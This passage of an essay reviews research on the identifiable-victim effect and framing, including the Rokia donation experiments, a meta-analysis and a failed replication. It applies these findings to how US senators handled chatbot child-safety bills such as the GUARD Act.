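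The fixed amount matters because Hoes and Gilardi let people rate every risk as high as they liked. People may be able to take on a new worry without giving up an old one, but a committee has limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on humanlike AI, says that the experiments weigh against distraction in individual minds but leave open how institutions distribute funding, expertise and regulatory attention. Ted Cruz could put children's bills ahead of a frontier bill in August 2026 even if no voter had stopped worrying about runaway AI.

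### One named victim or many

The idea that a named child moves people more than a statistic rests on a series of experiments about charity. In 2003 Deborah Small and George Loewenstein found that people gave more when a draw had already selected the victim than when it had yet to do so, even though they learned nothing else about the victim in either case. In 2005 Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov reported that people gave more to a single sick child than to a group of eight children, even when every child was identified by name and photograph.

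In the most famous version of this experiment, from 2007, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic paid people five dollars to fill in an unrelated questionnaire, then gave them a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children. Some letters described Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali. Others gave figures on food shortages affecting millions of Africans. People who read about Rokia gave $2.38 on average, and those who read the figures gave $1.14. People who read both gave $1.43, so the statistics seem to have weakened the story's effect.

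Later work has found a much weaker effect. A 2016 meta-analysis of 41 studies by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and people's willingness to help, which means identification accounted for about a quarter of one percent of the variation in responses. The effect was strongest under specific conditions, such as when people saw a photograph of one child living in poverty.

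In 2023 Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman reanalysed those studies and found signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results more readily than null ones. They also repeated the core of the 2007 experiments with about 1,000 people online and found no effect. Their participants made hypothetical donations, whereas the original ones gave real money, so the replication doesn't prove the first result false. But it is a strong reason not to explain a law by saying psychology has shown that people are especially moved by a single victim.

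Even the original result would not apply directly to legislation. A donor to Rokia believed the money would help a child like her. Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine have already died, and a chatbot law protects people its supporters cannot identify. Donors also give up money, while survey respondents who support a law do not, so there could be an effect on donations without one on political opinion, or the reverse.

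In *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991), the political scientist Shanto Iyengar showed viewers television reports on poverty that either followed one poor person or described general conditions. Viewers of the personal stories were more inclined to hold poor people responsible for their poverty. A story about one teenager harmed by AI could likewise lead an audience to blame the parents, though a lawsuit counters this by directing blame at a company.

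In 2008, Kimberly Gross tested newspaper columns that opposed mandatory minimum prison sentences. A column about one woman's long sentence aroused more sympathy and pity than one that used general evidence, and those feelings made readers more opposed to the sentences. On balance, though, the general column was more persuasive. Individual stories and general evidence may work better together than alone. The September 2025 Senate hearing used both.

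All of these experiments tested ordinary people who read or watched something briefly and alone, whereas the senators who approved the GUARD Act had bereaved parents in the room. An average effect close to zero on people reading a charity letter does not rule out a large effect on a politician who has to vote in front of a bereaved parent such as Megan Garcia.
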